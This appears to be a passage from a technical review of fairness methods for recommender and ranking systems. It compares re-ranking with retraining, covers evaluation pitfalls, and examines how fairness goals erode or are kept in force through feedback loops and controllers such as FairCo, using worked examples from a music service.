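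The same is true in the earlier example of training a single score. If listeners play B1 40% of the time, the average squared error of a score $s$ is $(s-0.40)^2+0.24$. Joint training uses this whole expression, while the correction uses only the distance $(s-0.40)^2$. The 0.24 doesn't affect the best choice of $s$, so with the earlier penalty and $\lambda=1$ both methods give a score of 0.463.

This equivalence requires the correction to use all the inputs that the base model used, so the correction is really a second model, whereas a typical re-ranking layer receives only scores and groups. Ordinary training must also reach the bottom of the bowl-shaped loss. The limit on the models in Woodworth and colleagues' second counterexample stops them from reaching it, so the two results are compatible. The theorem also excludes the standard embedding recommender, which isn't linear in its weights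 because it multiplies one set of learned numbers by another.

Ţifrea and colleagues say plainly that the theorem holds only for generalised linear models. For neural networks they have experiments instead. They keep the base model fixed and train a small additional model $T$, so that the final score is

$$f_{\text{fair}}(x)=f_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x)$$

The training keeps the final predictions close to the original ones and adds the same fairness penalty that joint training would use. In the main tests, the base model was a three-layer neural network and $T$ was only a linear model. The researchers converted several joint training methods this way and compared each with its original on tabular datasets, such as census records, criminal risk scores and exam results. Over ten runs with different random seeds, both versions made similar trade-offs between fairness and error.

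The corrections were also much faster. Tracing the whole trade-off on the census data took 85 and 113 minutes with two joint methods, but 12 and 15 minutes with the corresponding corrections, including the time to train the base model. When only a small fraction of the people in the data had group labels, joint training overfitted the few labelled examples and lost accuracy, while the correction remained accurate.

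The correction needs group labels only during training, because $T$ uses only the other inputs. A correction like FRAPPÉ's might therefore have worked in Google's pairwise experiment, where most items had no group label, though nobody has shown that one works on a ranking system that large.

### Cruz and Hardt's 11,000 models

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, tested whether the counterexamples matter on real data. Hundreds of papers had reported improvements on the 2016 method of adjusting thresholds, but Cruz and Hardt suspected that many of the comparisons were unfair. The newer methods often only reduced the gap in error rates, whereas researchers usually made the older method eliminate it, which lowers accuracy more. The methods also started from different base models, so a newer method could perform better just because its base model was better.

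They solve the second problem with a procedure they call unprocessing. Suppose ordinary model A has 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.30 between groups, while fairness-trained model B has 78% accuracy and a gap of 0.05, so neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing ignores fairness and resets B's thresholds for each group to maximize accuracy. If B reaches only 79%, A probably has the better underlying scores. They would then adjust A's thresholds until its gap is also 0.05 and check whether its accuracy is still above 78%.

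For the first problem, they wrote a linear program that finds the best thresholds for any permitted gap. They then compared 20 approaches: four standard types of model on their own, and 16 combinations of those models with methods that alter the data or the training. In each of 11 test scenarios, they trained 50 versions of each approach with different settings, for a total of 1,000 models per scenario. The scenarios drew on six datasets, five from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and one from a survey of medical spending. The tasks included predicting people's income, employment and health insurance, and the main tests compared four racial groups.

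In every scenario, Cruz and Hardt took the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted its thresholds. This model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within 95% confidence intervals. The methods that altered the training data generally did worst. One of the better joint training methods took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it started from.

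This is strong evidence that adjusting thresholds is enough for problems of this kind, but weaker evidence that fairness methods are useless in training. On three of the five census datasets, the most accurate model after unprocessing came from a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt think those methods produced more accurate scores, possibly because they used more computing power. A platform that trained only ordinary models might not have found those scores.

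The study also covers only tabular data, where each person is a row of facts such as age and occupation. The best models were all based on gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. Cruz and Hardt think these models' scores were probably close to the true probabilities, which would explain why the counterexamples didn't appear. The study didn't test ranking either. A recommender has to predict responses to millions of items from very sparse data, so its scores may be much further from the true probabilities, and only tests on recommendation data can show how much that matters.

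### Conditions that a recommender may break

The proof for rankings needs scores that are accurate for every group, not just on average. Suppose the independent label releases two new songs and the model, which has little data on either, scores both at 0.40. Listeners would play one 60% of the time and the other 20%. The average is correct, so a calibration check shows no error, but the re-ranking layer has no basis for choosing which song to promote. Putting a randomly chosen one in A4's place loses 0.022 of relevance on average, whereas choosing the better one would gain 0.065.

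New and small providers are likely to have this problem because the model has less data about them. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) studies rankings in which the model is more certain about some groups than others. Joint training can help if it makes the model use information that ordinary training ignored, as in the loan example. But if the information isn't in the data, a penalty can't supply it, and collecting more plays of the new songs would help more.

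The candidate set also has to be complete, since neither a bonus nor a retrained ranking model can promote a song that retrieval left out. *Query Exposure Prediction for Groups of Documents in Rankings* (2024) finds that adding a group's documents to a ranking of 100 can raise the group's exposure much more than moving up those already in the ranking.

Another assumption is that each item's value and exposure don't depend on the other items in the list. This fails if users stop looking once they find something they like. If a listener reaches the second song only when they don't play the first, an independent song in second place is seen 40% of the time behind A1, which has a 0.60 chance of being played, but 70% of the time behind a song with a 0.30 chance. Because the second slot's exposure depends on which song is first, a constant bonus may no longer give the best list.

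*Pareto-Optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Rankings with a DBN Exposure Model* (2022) works out the best trade-offs for a model in which an item's exposure depends on the items above it. Re-ranking can therefore still be optimal, but it needs a more complicated calculation and an accurate account of how users browse. If songs also change each other's appeal, for example because a third ballad in a row is tiresome, separate scores for each song don't contain enough information. The platform then needs a model that evaluates whole lists, which it could use in a re-ranking layer or build into the main recommender.

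Finally, the proof assumes the chances of a play are fixed, although each list affects what users hear and what the next model learns. If the service shows B1 today, it learns whether 0.40 was right. The proof ignores the value of that information, so a constant that is best for today's lists can be too small over a year.

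## Measuring the cost in accuracy on real data

Nobody seems to have compared re-ranking and retraining on recommenders as thoroughly as Cruz and Hardt did on tabular data, and several published comparisons change other things along with the method being tested.

### What a fair comparison requires

Re-ranking and retraining should be compared on the same base model. *FairDiverse* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit of 28 fairness and diversity methods, with sample results on data from the video game shop Steam. It reports that the re-ranking methods were fairer than the ones that change training. On the Gini index, which is 0 when exposure is equal and approaches 1 when one party gets all of it, the re-ranking methods scored between 0.14 and 0.53 and the training methods between 0.67 and 0.75. But the training methods used BPR as their base model, while the re-ranking methods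 used DMF. The tables don't include results for either model without adjustment, so readers can't tell whether DMF's lists were more equal to begin with.

The accuracy figures aren't comparable either. The best training method has an NDCG of 0.32, measured against what users actually chose. Every re-ranking method scores above 0.92, but only when measured against the base model's original list. Xu and colleagues say they aren't trying to compare the methods, which all ran at default settings.

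Default settings suit some methods better than others, and researchers who tune only their own method give it a further advantage. The survey *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) cites earlier work showing that inconsistent test procedures can create an illusion of progress.

Re-ranking methods also have to be compared on the same candidates. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, gave re-ranking methods 20, 50 or 100 candidates from which to choose a list of ten. Longer candidate lists gave fairer but less accurate results. A researcher could therefore change both the fairness gain and the accuracy loss measured for the same re-ranking layer just by changing the number of candidates.

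The choice of re-ranking method matters at least as much. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance*, applied three methods to the same 25 candidates from the same model. These are the results for lists of ten on data from Last.fm, with the Gini index calculated across individual items:

| Re-ranking method | NDCG | Gini index |
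|---|---|---|
| None | 0.261 | 0.872 |
| Greedy substitution | 0.252 | 0.840 |
| Borda count | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| CombMNZ | 0.115 | 0.728 |

Greedy substitution swaps common items for rare ones where the predicted loss of relevance is smallest. Borda count and CombMNZ merge the relevance ranking with a ranking that favours rarely recommended items. CombMNZ's Gini index is only 0.02 lower than Borda count's, but its NDCG is about a third lower. Because CombMNZ is such a weak re-ranker, a training method that beat it would have shown very little about how training compares with re-ranking in general.

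Finally, the comparison should match the two approaches at several levels of the stakeholder goal. A re-ranking layer that is more accurate than a retrained model when both give small providers 20% of exposure could still be less accurate at 40%. The researcher therefore needs to plot accuracy against the stakeholder goal for each method, and most training methods need a separate training run for each point. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) presents a method, Cofair, that produces several levels of fairness between groups of users from one training run, and its tests compare five of them.

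### PFA: a small trained layer on a frozen model

Li and Hong (2026), in *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment*, tested four training methods and four re-ranking methods on the same base models, along with their own method, PFA. Like FRAPPÉ, PFA keeps the base model frozen and trains a small correction that it adds to the scores. PFA's correction comes from a neural network, the adapter, which uses the base model's embeddings for the user and the item. The default adapter has only 2,113 parameters, and a platform that changes its goal can retrain the adapter alone.

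The training compares each provider's share of exposure, $p_s$, with a target share, $t_s$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,t)=\sum_s p_s\log\frac{p_s}{t_s}$$

The divergence is zero when the shares match the targets. If two providers should each get half, a 90–10 split gives a divergence of 0.368 and a 60–40 split gives 0.020. A smooth approximation of sorting, similar in purpose to soft ranking, supplies the gradients.

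Li and Hong apply the divergence at two levels. They divide providers by past exposure into the top 20%, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%, and minimise

$$\lambda_1 D(p^G\|t^G)+\lambda_2\sum_c p^G_c\,D(p^{(c)}\|t^{(c)})+\lambda_3\,(1-\mathrm{NDCG})$$

The first term compares the groups' total shares, $p^G$, with their targets, which are a third each in the experiments. The second compares providers within each group $c$, and the third protects accuracy. Without the second term, a group could reach its target with a few members getting nearly all of its share. Li and Hong found a milder form of this problem with CPFair, which gave the middle and bottom groups more exposure but distributed it less equally within them.

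The tests used Amazon reviews of beauty products and of films and television, with brands as the providers, and beer reviews from RateBeer, with brewers as the providers. Each dataset had between 10,000 and 12,500 users. The table gives NDCG and then the Gini index across providers, both for lists of 20 items. SDRO and FairDual give more weight to badly served groups during training, while CPFair re-ranks the recommender's output.

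| Data and base model | No adjustment | SDRO | FairDual | CPFair | PFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, BPRMF | 0.1000 / 0.7260 | 0.0935 / 0.6305 | 0.0934 / 0.6457 | 0.0932 / 0.6426 | 0.0943 / 0.6282 |
| Films and TV, BPRMF | 0.1137 / 0.7727 | 0.0995 / 0.6598 | 0.0969 / 0.6519 | 0.0944 / 0.6469 | 0.1066 / 0.6403 |
| RateBeer, BPRMF | 0.4952 / 0.9424 | 0.4152 / 0.8625 | timed out | 0.3909 / 0.8732 | 0.4284 / 0.8467 |
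| Beauty, LightGCN | 0.1254 / 0.7102 | 0.1012 / 0.6624 | 0.1150 / 0.6875 | 0.1111 / 0.6529 | 0.1204 / 0.6428 |
| Beauty, SGL | 0.1639 / 0.6973 | 0.1225 / 0.6627 | 0.1439 / 0.6577 | 0.1344 / 0.6562 | 0.1507 / 0.6386 |

In all five settings, PFA had the highest NDCG and the lowest Gini index of the nine fairness methods. But its lead over SDRO in the first row is tiny, and the results are averages of three runs with no indication of how much the runs varied. Compared with the unadjusted model, PFA's loss of accuracy ranges from 4% on beauty products with LightGCN to 13% on RateBeer, which Li and Hong call negligible.

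PFA's advantage also depends on the measure of inequality. Li and Hong used the Gini index to choose which version of each model to report. They also report the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of providers' exposure divided by the mean. On that measure, the re-ranking methods CPFair and TaxRank beat PFA in every setting. With BPRMF on beauty products, PFA scores 2.25, worse than the unadjusted model's 2.07. The coefficient is sensitive to a few providers with very high exposure, so a platform worried about dominant sellers might prefer CPFair.

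Among the older methods, neither re-ranking nor retraining is consistently better. On beauty products, the better method depends on the base model. SDRO beats CPFair on both NDCG and the Gini index with BPRMF, but CPFair beats SDRO on both with LightGCN and SGL. On films and television, FairDual and TaxRank are almost identical, with NDCG of 0.0969 and 0.0965 and Gini indices of 0.6519 and 0.6518.

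These comparisons satisfy the first rule, and Li and Hong retuned the rival methods on each dataset. But the comparisons mostly give one point per method and omit the number of candidates the re-ranking methods received. The methods also have different goals. CPFair, for instance, originally balanced popular and unpopular items, not brands.

Reporting a single trade-off between accuracy and fairness can leave out others that a platform might prefer. In a small side experiment, Li and Hong tried adapters of different sizes on the beauty data, including a linear one with 65 parameters. The linear adapter had an NDCG of 0.0996 and a Gini index of 0.6585. It achieved about two-thirds of the full adapter's improvement in the Gini index and lost 0.4% of NDCG, compared with 5.7% for the full adapter. Li and Hong describe its fairness as poor, but many platforms would probably accept this trade-off.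 A linear adapter adds the user's part of the correction equally to all of that user's items, so it changes their order only through a fixed bonus or penalty for each item. This is close to the constant bonus that is optimal when the scores are right.

### End-to-end and two-stage fair ranking

Two-stage methods first estimate relevance and then re-rank, while end-to-end methods train for relevance and fairness together. Yadav and colleagues compared the two on web searches from Microsoft's Bing and on German credit applications, with 20 candidates in each ranking. The clicks were simulated, but they had relevance labels to check the results against.

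On the credit data, the two-stage method brought the disparity between groups close to zero. On the Bing data, end-to-end training reduced the disparity but the two-stage method couldn't, because its first-stage relevance model underestimated relevance by 14.05% for one group and only 0.09% for the other. On the credit data, the model's errors were similar for both groups, at 15.86% and 19.47%. When Yadav and colleagues gave the same re-ranking method the true relevances for the Bing data, the disparity almost disappeared.

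This is good evidence that uneven errors can make re-ranking fail. It's weaker evidence that retraining is the remedy, because a platform that knew about the error could multiply the first group's scores by about 1.16 before re-ranking. That would correct the average error, though not the errors for individual pages. Joint training also failed when it didn't correct the clicks for position. An earlier end-to-end method lost accuracy and became less fair on both datasets as the weight on fairness rose.

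Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026), in *Scoring Is Not Enough*, found a case where the advantage is reversed. Assuming the true relevances are known, they show that a model that scores items separately can't always reach the best trade-off, however it is trained. Their argument uses lists of four equally relevant songs, and the goal is for each label's songs to get the same average exposure within every list. One list has one song from label A and three from label B, and another has the reverse.

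If the model scores A's songs higher, the lone A song comes first in the first list and gets an exposure of 1, while B's three songs average 0.521. In the second list, A's three songs average 0.710 and the lone B song gets 0.431. The gaps are 0.479 and 0.280, and scoring B's songs higher only swaps them between the two lists. A re-ranking layer can position a song according to the rest of the list, so it can put the lone song second in both lists, which reduces each gap to 0.013 without losing any relevance.

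Random scores don't solve the problem if fairness has to hold in each list. If it only has to hold on average, showing each order equally often would equalise the labels' exposure here. Singh and colleagues also tested a re-ranking method called beam search, which builds a list step by step, keeping several promising partial lists instead of only the best one. It often came close to the best possible trade-offs.

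### Does joint training usually give better trade-offs?

Pitoura and colleagues say that training on a joint objective typically gives a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than re-ranking, because it balances the two directly. They give no experiment to support this. *Learning Fair Ranking Policies via Differentiable Optimization of Ordered Weighted Averages* (2024) similarly says that re-ranking generally guarantees fairness but lowers accuracy, because it is separate from the learning of relevance. But the FairDiverse paper says that researchers typically consider re-ranking the most effective approach.

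The argument for joint training is incomplete, since a re-ranking layer's objective can also balance relevance against the goal. Joint training has an advantage when the base model's scores are misleading for one group, as in Yadav and colleagues' Bing experiment and Singh and Joachims' synthetic test. But in Li and Hong's results, which approach performs better depends on the base model, and the best method leaves that model unchanged. The evidence that joint training sometimes performs better is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it usually does. Stronger support for the latter would require full curves for well-tuned versions of both approaches on several datasets.

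### Combining treatments

A platform can intervene at more than one stage. Boratto, Fenu and Marras (2021), in *Combining Mitigation Treatments against Biases in Personalized Rankings*, combined a change to the data with a change to the loss. The data treatment balances the training examples, so the item a user chose is compared equally often with more popular and less popular items. The loss treatment penalises any correlation between an item's popularity and its predicted relevance. The table shows the results for one of their two base models on film ratings from MovieLens and online courses from COCO. Equal opportunity is 1 when all items have the same chance of reaching users who want them.

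| Treatment | MovieLens NDCG | MovieLens equal opportunity | COCO NDCG | COCO equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Data only | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Loss only | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

On COCO, the combination was best on both measures, although the numbers are so small that rounding could account for much of the gain in NDCG. On MovieLens, it beat the data treatment on both measures but lost a quarter of the original NDCG. The loss treatment kept more accuracy but achieved less equality, so the table doesn't show which would be more accurate at the same level of equality. Boratto and colleagues didn't test re-ranking.

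Before re-ranking with a method called FairMatch, Mansoury and colleagues replaced each rating with its percentile among all the ratings for the same item, so a 4 counts for less on a film that most people gave a 5. Popular items tend to have higher ratings, so this reduces their advantage. On MovieLens, FairMatch with the original ratings and 100 candidates recommended 25.3% of films at least once, with an accuracy (NDCG) of 0.068. With percentiles and 20 candidates, it recommended 33.5%, with an NDCG of 0.11.

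The shorter candidate list explains some of the gain in accuracy, but it would normally reduce the variety of films. Better base scores evidently gave the layer better candidates to choose from. They can also speed up re-ranking by allowing a shorter list, since another of the methods took 3.7 times as long with 100 candidates as with 20. The approach works only with models that learn from ratings, so it can't help one trained only on clicks.

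### Distance to the Pareto frontier

When one method is more accurate and another is fairer, researchers often want a single number to compare them. *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* (2025) proposes the distance between a model's results and a point on the Pareto frontier. If the model has relevance $r$ and fairness $f$, and the reference point is $(r^*,f^*)$, the distance is

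$$d=\sqrt{(r-r^*)^2+(f-f^*)^2}$$

Rampisela and colleagues build the frontier from the test data. They start with the best possible lists, made from items that users chose, and repeatedly replace the most frequently recommended item with a rare one. They calculate relevance and fairness after each replacement and stop when exposure is as even as possible. A setting $\alpha$ determines how far along the resulting curve the reference point lies, from 0 at the most relevant end to 1 at the fairest. On samples small enough to check every possible list, the method found the exact frontier at least 93% of the time.

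The model closest to the reference point is not always the one with the highest average. Suppose the reference point is 0.8 on both measures. A model with relevance 0.3 and fairness 0.8 has an average of 0.55 and a distance of 0.50. A model with 0.5 on both has a lower average, 0.50, but is closer, at 0.42. Across 16 combinations of recommenders and re-ranking methods on six datasets, the best one by average differed from the best one by distance in 29% of comparisons.

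But the distance has a serious weakness when every model is far from perfect relevance. On the video dataset QK-video, a simple model with re-ranking has an NDCG of 0.011 and a fairness score of 0.98, while a neural model has 0.038 and 0.51. The reference point is close to 1 on both measures, so the distances are about 0.99 and 1.08. The simple model therefore ranks better, even though its NDCG is less than a third of the neural model's. Rampisela and colleagues acknowledge that one measure can dominate in such cases. Their tests also cover only equality between individual items, so a platform with a target for small sellers would need a different fairness measure. When choosing between two methods, it is easier to interpret their NDCG at the same level of exposure than this distance.

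### What offline tests leave out

All of these experiments are offline, so no user responded to the adjusted lists. The usual test compares each list with the user's past choices, so it counts a recommended item as a mistake if the user never saw it.

If listeners would play B1 50% of the time, replacing A4 with it improves position-weighted relevance by 1.5%. But if the old system never showed B1, an offline test would have no recorded plays of it and would show a 14% loss. This error affects both re-ranking and retraining, though not necessarily equally, because a method that promotes items users already found will lose less measured accuracy than one that promotes unseen items. Mansoury and colleagues similarly note that some of the lost accuracy in their own results may reflect popularity bias in the test data.

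Offline tests also miss how people change their behaviour. Listeners might tire of unfamiliar songs or come to like them, and a label that gets more exposure might release more music. Simulations can explore some of these effects but rarely include re-ranking. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reviewed 24 studies that tested treatments in changing environments and found that 17 changed the training and only three changed the re-ranking. LinkedIn's live experiment included users' responses but didn't test a model trained for the same goal.

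## Keeping the goal in force as the model is retrained

Platforms keep retraining their recommenders on new responses. A re-ranking layer that worked with one version of the model may fail with the next, even if nobody has changed it.

Suppose the music service adds a fixed bonus of 0.06 to the independent label's scores. This lifts B1 from 0.40 to 0.46, just above A4 at 0.45. After retraining, the model scores A4 at 0.48 and B1 at 0.37, with the other songs unchanged. The bonus now lifts B1 only to 0.43, so the song drops off the list. A reserved slot still puts B1 in fourth place, but the gap between the two songs' original scores has grown from 0.05 to 0.11.

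| Layer | Label's exposure before | Relevance lost before | Label's exposure after | Relevance lost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus of 0.06 | 16.8% | 0.022 | 0% | 0 |
| One reserved slot | 16.8% | 0.022 | 16.8% | 0.047 |

Both rows are examples of erosion, in which a layer loses its effect or reduces relevance more as the model or its data change. The bonus loses its effect without causing a software error, and an engineer who tracks only lost relevance will see an improvement.

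### How the layer changes the training data

The interaction log records the re-ranked list and users' responses to it, and the next model trains on that log. The re-ranking layer therefore influences the scores it will later adjust.

Retraining can make the model's play-rate estimates less accurate. Suppose 1,000 listeners are shown B1 in fourth place and 431 of them look at it, as the position weight predicts. If 40% of those play it, the log contains 172 plays. A model that counts all 1,000 displays as chances to play will estimate B1's play rate from them at 0.17. If such displays make up about 13% of the data on B1, and the rest still give a rate of 0.40, the new estimate is 0.37.

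A4's score can rise for a related reason. The reserved slot removes A4 from the lists where it came fourth, so only listeners for whom it ranks in the top three now see it. These listeners like the song more than average and are more likely to look at it in those positions. A model that can't distinguish them from other listeners will raise A4's score for everyone.

The choice of layer also affects whose responses to B1 are logged. Suppose half the listeners would play it 40% of the time and the other half 10%. A reserved slot shows B1 to everyone, for an average play rate of 25%, while a bonus shows it only to the first half, for a rate of 40%. A model that personalises well can learn each half's rate from the reserved slot's log, but a weaker one may lower B1's score even for the listeners who like it.

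The same process can instead correct a mistake. If listeners would play B1 half the time, the old model's estimate of 0.40 was too low, and it kept the song off the list, which prevented the service from finding out. Once the layer is in place, showing the song about 400 times brings the standard error of its estimated play rate down to 0.025, and the service can be fairly confident that B1 beats A4's 0.45. After retraining, B1 may reach the list without the layer's help.

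### Simulations of repeated retraining

Models differ in how much they drift even without a re-ranking layer. In *Oh, Behave!*, Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) retrained six recommenders 100 times on data from about 12,000 Last.fm users, adding one simulated play per user in each round. Music from the user's own country made up 18% of the original plays. By the last round, it made up about 11% of NeuMF's recommendations, a relative drop of 39.7%, but its share was almost unchanged with ItemKNN, an older method that recommends items similar to those a user has already played.

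NeuMF was the least accurate of the personalised models at the start, so poor tuning may explain part of its drift. Still, a platform that switched between these two models would probably need a very different layer to keep local music at 18%. The average share of local music can also stay steady while individual users' listening changes. ItemKNN kept that average steady but changed the mix of countries in users' listening histories more than any other personalised model did.

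Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, added a layer to this kind of simulation that moved every male artist down a fixed number of places. They had interviewed nine musicians, who wanted platforms to gradually give women more exposure. Women made up about 25% of the artists in the base model's lists, as they did in users' listening, but the first woman appeared at an average position of almost 8. After this re-ranking, the simulated listeners played all ten recommended artists and the researchers retrained the model. They repeated the cycle 20 times.

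Moving male artists down seven places raised women's share of recommendations to almost 2 percentage points above their share of listening, and reduced NDCG by an average of 4.9%. Moving them down 20 places raised the share by more than 6 points and reduced NDCG by 15.0%. Retraining reinforced the effect. The model began to rank women higher by itself, so the re-ranking layer had fewer artists to move in later rounds.

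However, listeners in the simulation played everything the layer promoted, so disappointing responses couldn't have caused any erosion. *It's Not You, It's Me* (Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer, 2024) relaxed that assumption. It tested two base models with several re-ranking methods, including FA\*IR, on four kinds of simulated listener, and retrained the models for five rounds. One kind of listener plays each artist with a probability of 0.5 and gives up with a probability of 0.3 after each, so it reaches the tenth slot only 4% of the time. Another behaves the same way but is 10% more likely to play men.

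The choice of re-ranking method affected women's exposure much more than the kind of listener did, and exposure changed little from round to round. This is encouraging, but in all four versions the chance of a play is independent of whether the listener likes the artist, so the simulations provide little evidence about a layer that promotes items many users don't want. With BPR as the base model, the results also fluctuated without a clear trend, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of this was random variation between training runs.

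Real listeners may respond well to such changes. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer cite a field study at Spotify by Epps-Darling and colleagues (2020), in which recommending more tracks by women led to a continuing rise in women's share of the music users chose for themselves. The study didn't examine whether this rise affected later recommendations.

Starting the intervention early seems to help. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* (2025) tests a method that controls which creators users see first, so that good newcomers get a chance. When the platform began using it with less than 5% of the interaction history, the method gave fair outcomes more than 70% of the time on average. It became less effective as biased history accumulated.

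Few studies test retraining directly. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* cites an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies used offline tests that ignored model updates. Its own review screened 347 papers and kept 24 studies, about half of which measured only performance, not fairness. In 2020, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* listed testing popularity-bias treatments inside the feedback loop as future work.

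### Equal exposure with growing inequality

A layer can hold exposure steady and still miss the outcome the platform cares about. *Long-term Dynamics of Fairness Intervention in Connection Recommender Systems* (Akpinar, Nandy and colleagues, 2022) simulated a "people you may know" feature for 1,000 members, 65% of them in a majority group. Over 2,500 steps, members received lists of 20 people and connected with some of them. Majority members started with about 30% more connections on average, and with no intervention their lead grew to 60%.

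The researchers then re-ranked the lists so that both groups received equal exposure per member. The majority's share of exposure fell from 75.5% to 66.3%, close to its share of the population. The gap in average network size still grew, but more slowly, and the average minority member had only 2.1 more connections than without the intervention. Majority members requested recommendations more often, and the recommendations they appeared in were more likely to lead to a connection.

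The scores changed as members' connections changed, but the researchers kept the scoring formula fixed and never re-estimated it from new data, so the result shows feedback through the network rather than erosion by retraining. On a real platform, both could happen at once.

A simpler model in the same paper shows why equal exposure isn't enough. New members arrive one at a time, 35% of them from the minority, and each makes one connection. The platform recommends minority members 35% of the time. Suppose a recommendation succeeds 70% of the time within a group and 30% across groups, and the platform keeps trying until one succeeds. The chance that a newcomer from the minority connects to a fellow member of the minority is

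$$\frac{0.35\times0.7}{0.35\times0.7+0.65\times0.3}=0.557$$

A newcomer from the majority has a 0.188 chance of connecting to someone in the minority. Minority members therefore receive 31.7% of the newcomers' connections, although they make up 35% of the population. Counting both ends of each connection, their share settles at 33.3%, compared with 32.2% without equal exposure. The equal-exposure rule removes about two-fifths of the shortfall, and running it for longer won't remove the rest.

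Akpinar and colleagues also tested a rule that equalises members' expected connections instead of their exposure. It did slightly better, with an average gain of 2.6 connections, but it couldn't change who requested recommendations, and the gap still grew. They prove that, in the simpler model, a rule can achieve lasting equality if it responds to the network's current state, for example by recommending minority members more often when they are behind.

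### Correcting the log

If the next model underrates B1 because few people look at the fourth slot, the direct remedy is to correct the data. Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, estimate an item's average relevance over $T$ visits as

$$\hat R(i)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_t(i)}{p_t(i)}$$

where $c_t(i)$ is 1 if the user plays the item at visit $t$, and $p_t(i)$ is the probability that the user looked at it. B1's 172 plays in fourth place then count as 172/0.431, or about 400, and 400 plays in 1,000 visits give the correct estimate of 0.40. A similar correction works inside the training loss of a personalised model.

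In a simulated news feed, the average error of the uncorrected estimates stayed at about 0.25 no matter how many users arrived, while the error of the corrected estimates approached zero. The correction requires a good estimate of how attention falls for items lower in the ranking, which a platform can get by occasionally swapping items and comparing their clicks.

It also requires every item to have some chance of reaching the user. If the layer always replaces A4 with B1, the service collects no new data on A4 in those lists, and no weighting can supply it. A lottery avoids this, for example by showing B1 in fourth place 60% of the time and A4 otherwise. The chance that a listener sees B1 there is then 0.6 × 0.431, or 0.259. A thousand visits yield about 103 plays of B1, and dividing by 0.259 again gives about 400. The service has to record the 60% when it shows the list, because the figure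 may be impossible to work out after the layer changes.

Rare displays make the estimates noisy. If the service shows a song in fourth place in only 1% of visits, each play counts as 232. Showing items completely at random would give cleaner data, but it would fill lists with things people don't want. Google compromises by using random pairs in a small share of requests.

In the master's thesis *Algorithmc bias in Recommender Systems*, Petrov (2026) notes that researchers rarely test fairness methods on randomly collected data, and finds that such data helps only some of them.

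### Controllers that adjust the bonus

Correcting the log makes the scores more accurate, but they can still change, and a fixed bonus won't adjust when they do. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) argues that a one-time fix may fail because the feedback that caused the imbalance keeps operating. It recommends steering fairness over time, much as a thermostat holds a temperature.

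Morik and colleagues' method, FairCo, works this way. It measures the gap between groups as Singh and Joachims's training method does, by exposure relative to relevance. The final ranking sorts items by

$$\hat R(i\mid u)+\lambda\,\mathrm{err}_t(i)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t(i)$ is the shortfall that the item's group has accumulated so far against the best-served group. The bonus grows as long as the shortfall does.

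In the six-song case with the original scores, every visit without an independent song adds 1.22 to the label's shortfall. Morik and colleagues used $\lambda=0.01$ in all their experiments, which would raise the bonus by 0.0122 per visit. Starting from zero, the bonus passes the 0.05 that B1 needs after five visits. If B1 needs 0.11 because the model has changed, the bonus passes that after ten visits, without anyone having to notice that the old bonus stopped working. The bonus keeps growing after B1 reaches fourth place, because the label's exposure is still less than proportional to its relevance. When B1 is in second place, the two labels' exposure is almost proportional to their relevance.

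Morik and colleagues prove that the average gap between groups shrinks to zero whatever relevance model the platform uses, as long as its scores lie between 0 and 1. This works because a bonus above 1 outweighs any difference in scores, so the whole under-served group moves ahead of the better-served one. For a new service with these six songs, the gap is guaranteed to be below about $102/T$ after $T$ visits, or about 0.01 after 10,000 visits. A larger $\lambda$ corrects the gap faster but can make exposure swing back and forth.

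The researchers also tested FairCo with frequent retraining, on 100 films from five studios. Simulated users responded according to predicted ratings, so promoting an unwanted film could produce a poor response, unlike in the music simulations. The researchers updated the model after every ten users, and FairCo kept the studios' exposure close to proportional with a small loss of NDCG. But the training data were corrected for position, so the test doesn't show how well the controller would work with a distorted log.

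The guarantee assumes a fixed target, but FairCo's target depends on estimated relevance. Exposure proportional to relevance gives the independent label 25% with the original scores and 23.9% with the retrained ones. If the lower scores came from an uncorrected log, the controller would meet its target accurately, but the target would be too low and could shrink further with each retraining. A fixed target of 25% avoids this, but the controller would then keep promoting the label even if listeners really had lost interest.

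### Giving uncertain items a chance

A controller can raise an item's exposure without revealing which of a provider's items deserve it. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *LTP-MMF*, study what happens when the model treats unseen items as rejected. They simulated 100 rounds with 512 users and a recommender that always found the best trade-off between predicted preferences and the exposure of the worst-off provider. Even so, the weakest providers did badly over time, especially when lists were short, because the predicted relevance of their unseen items fell, leaving fewer chances to correct it.

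The remedy, LTP-MMF, adds a bonus for uncertainty. In its simplest form, such a method ranks items by

$$\hat s(u,i)+\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of times users have looked at the item and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. With $\beta=0.5$, a song gets a bonus of 0.10 after 25 looks but only 0.01 after 2,500. A new song therefore gets an early trial, and if listeners don't play it, the bonus fades.

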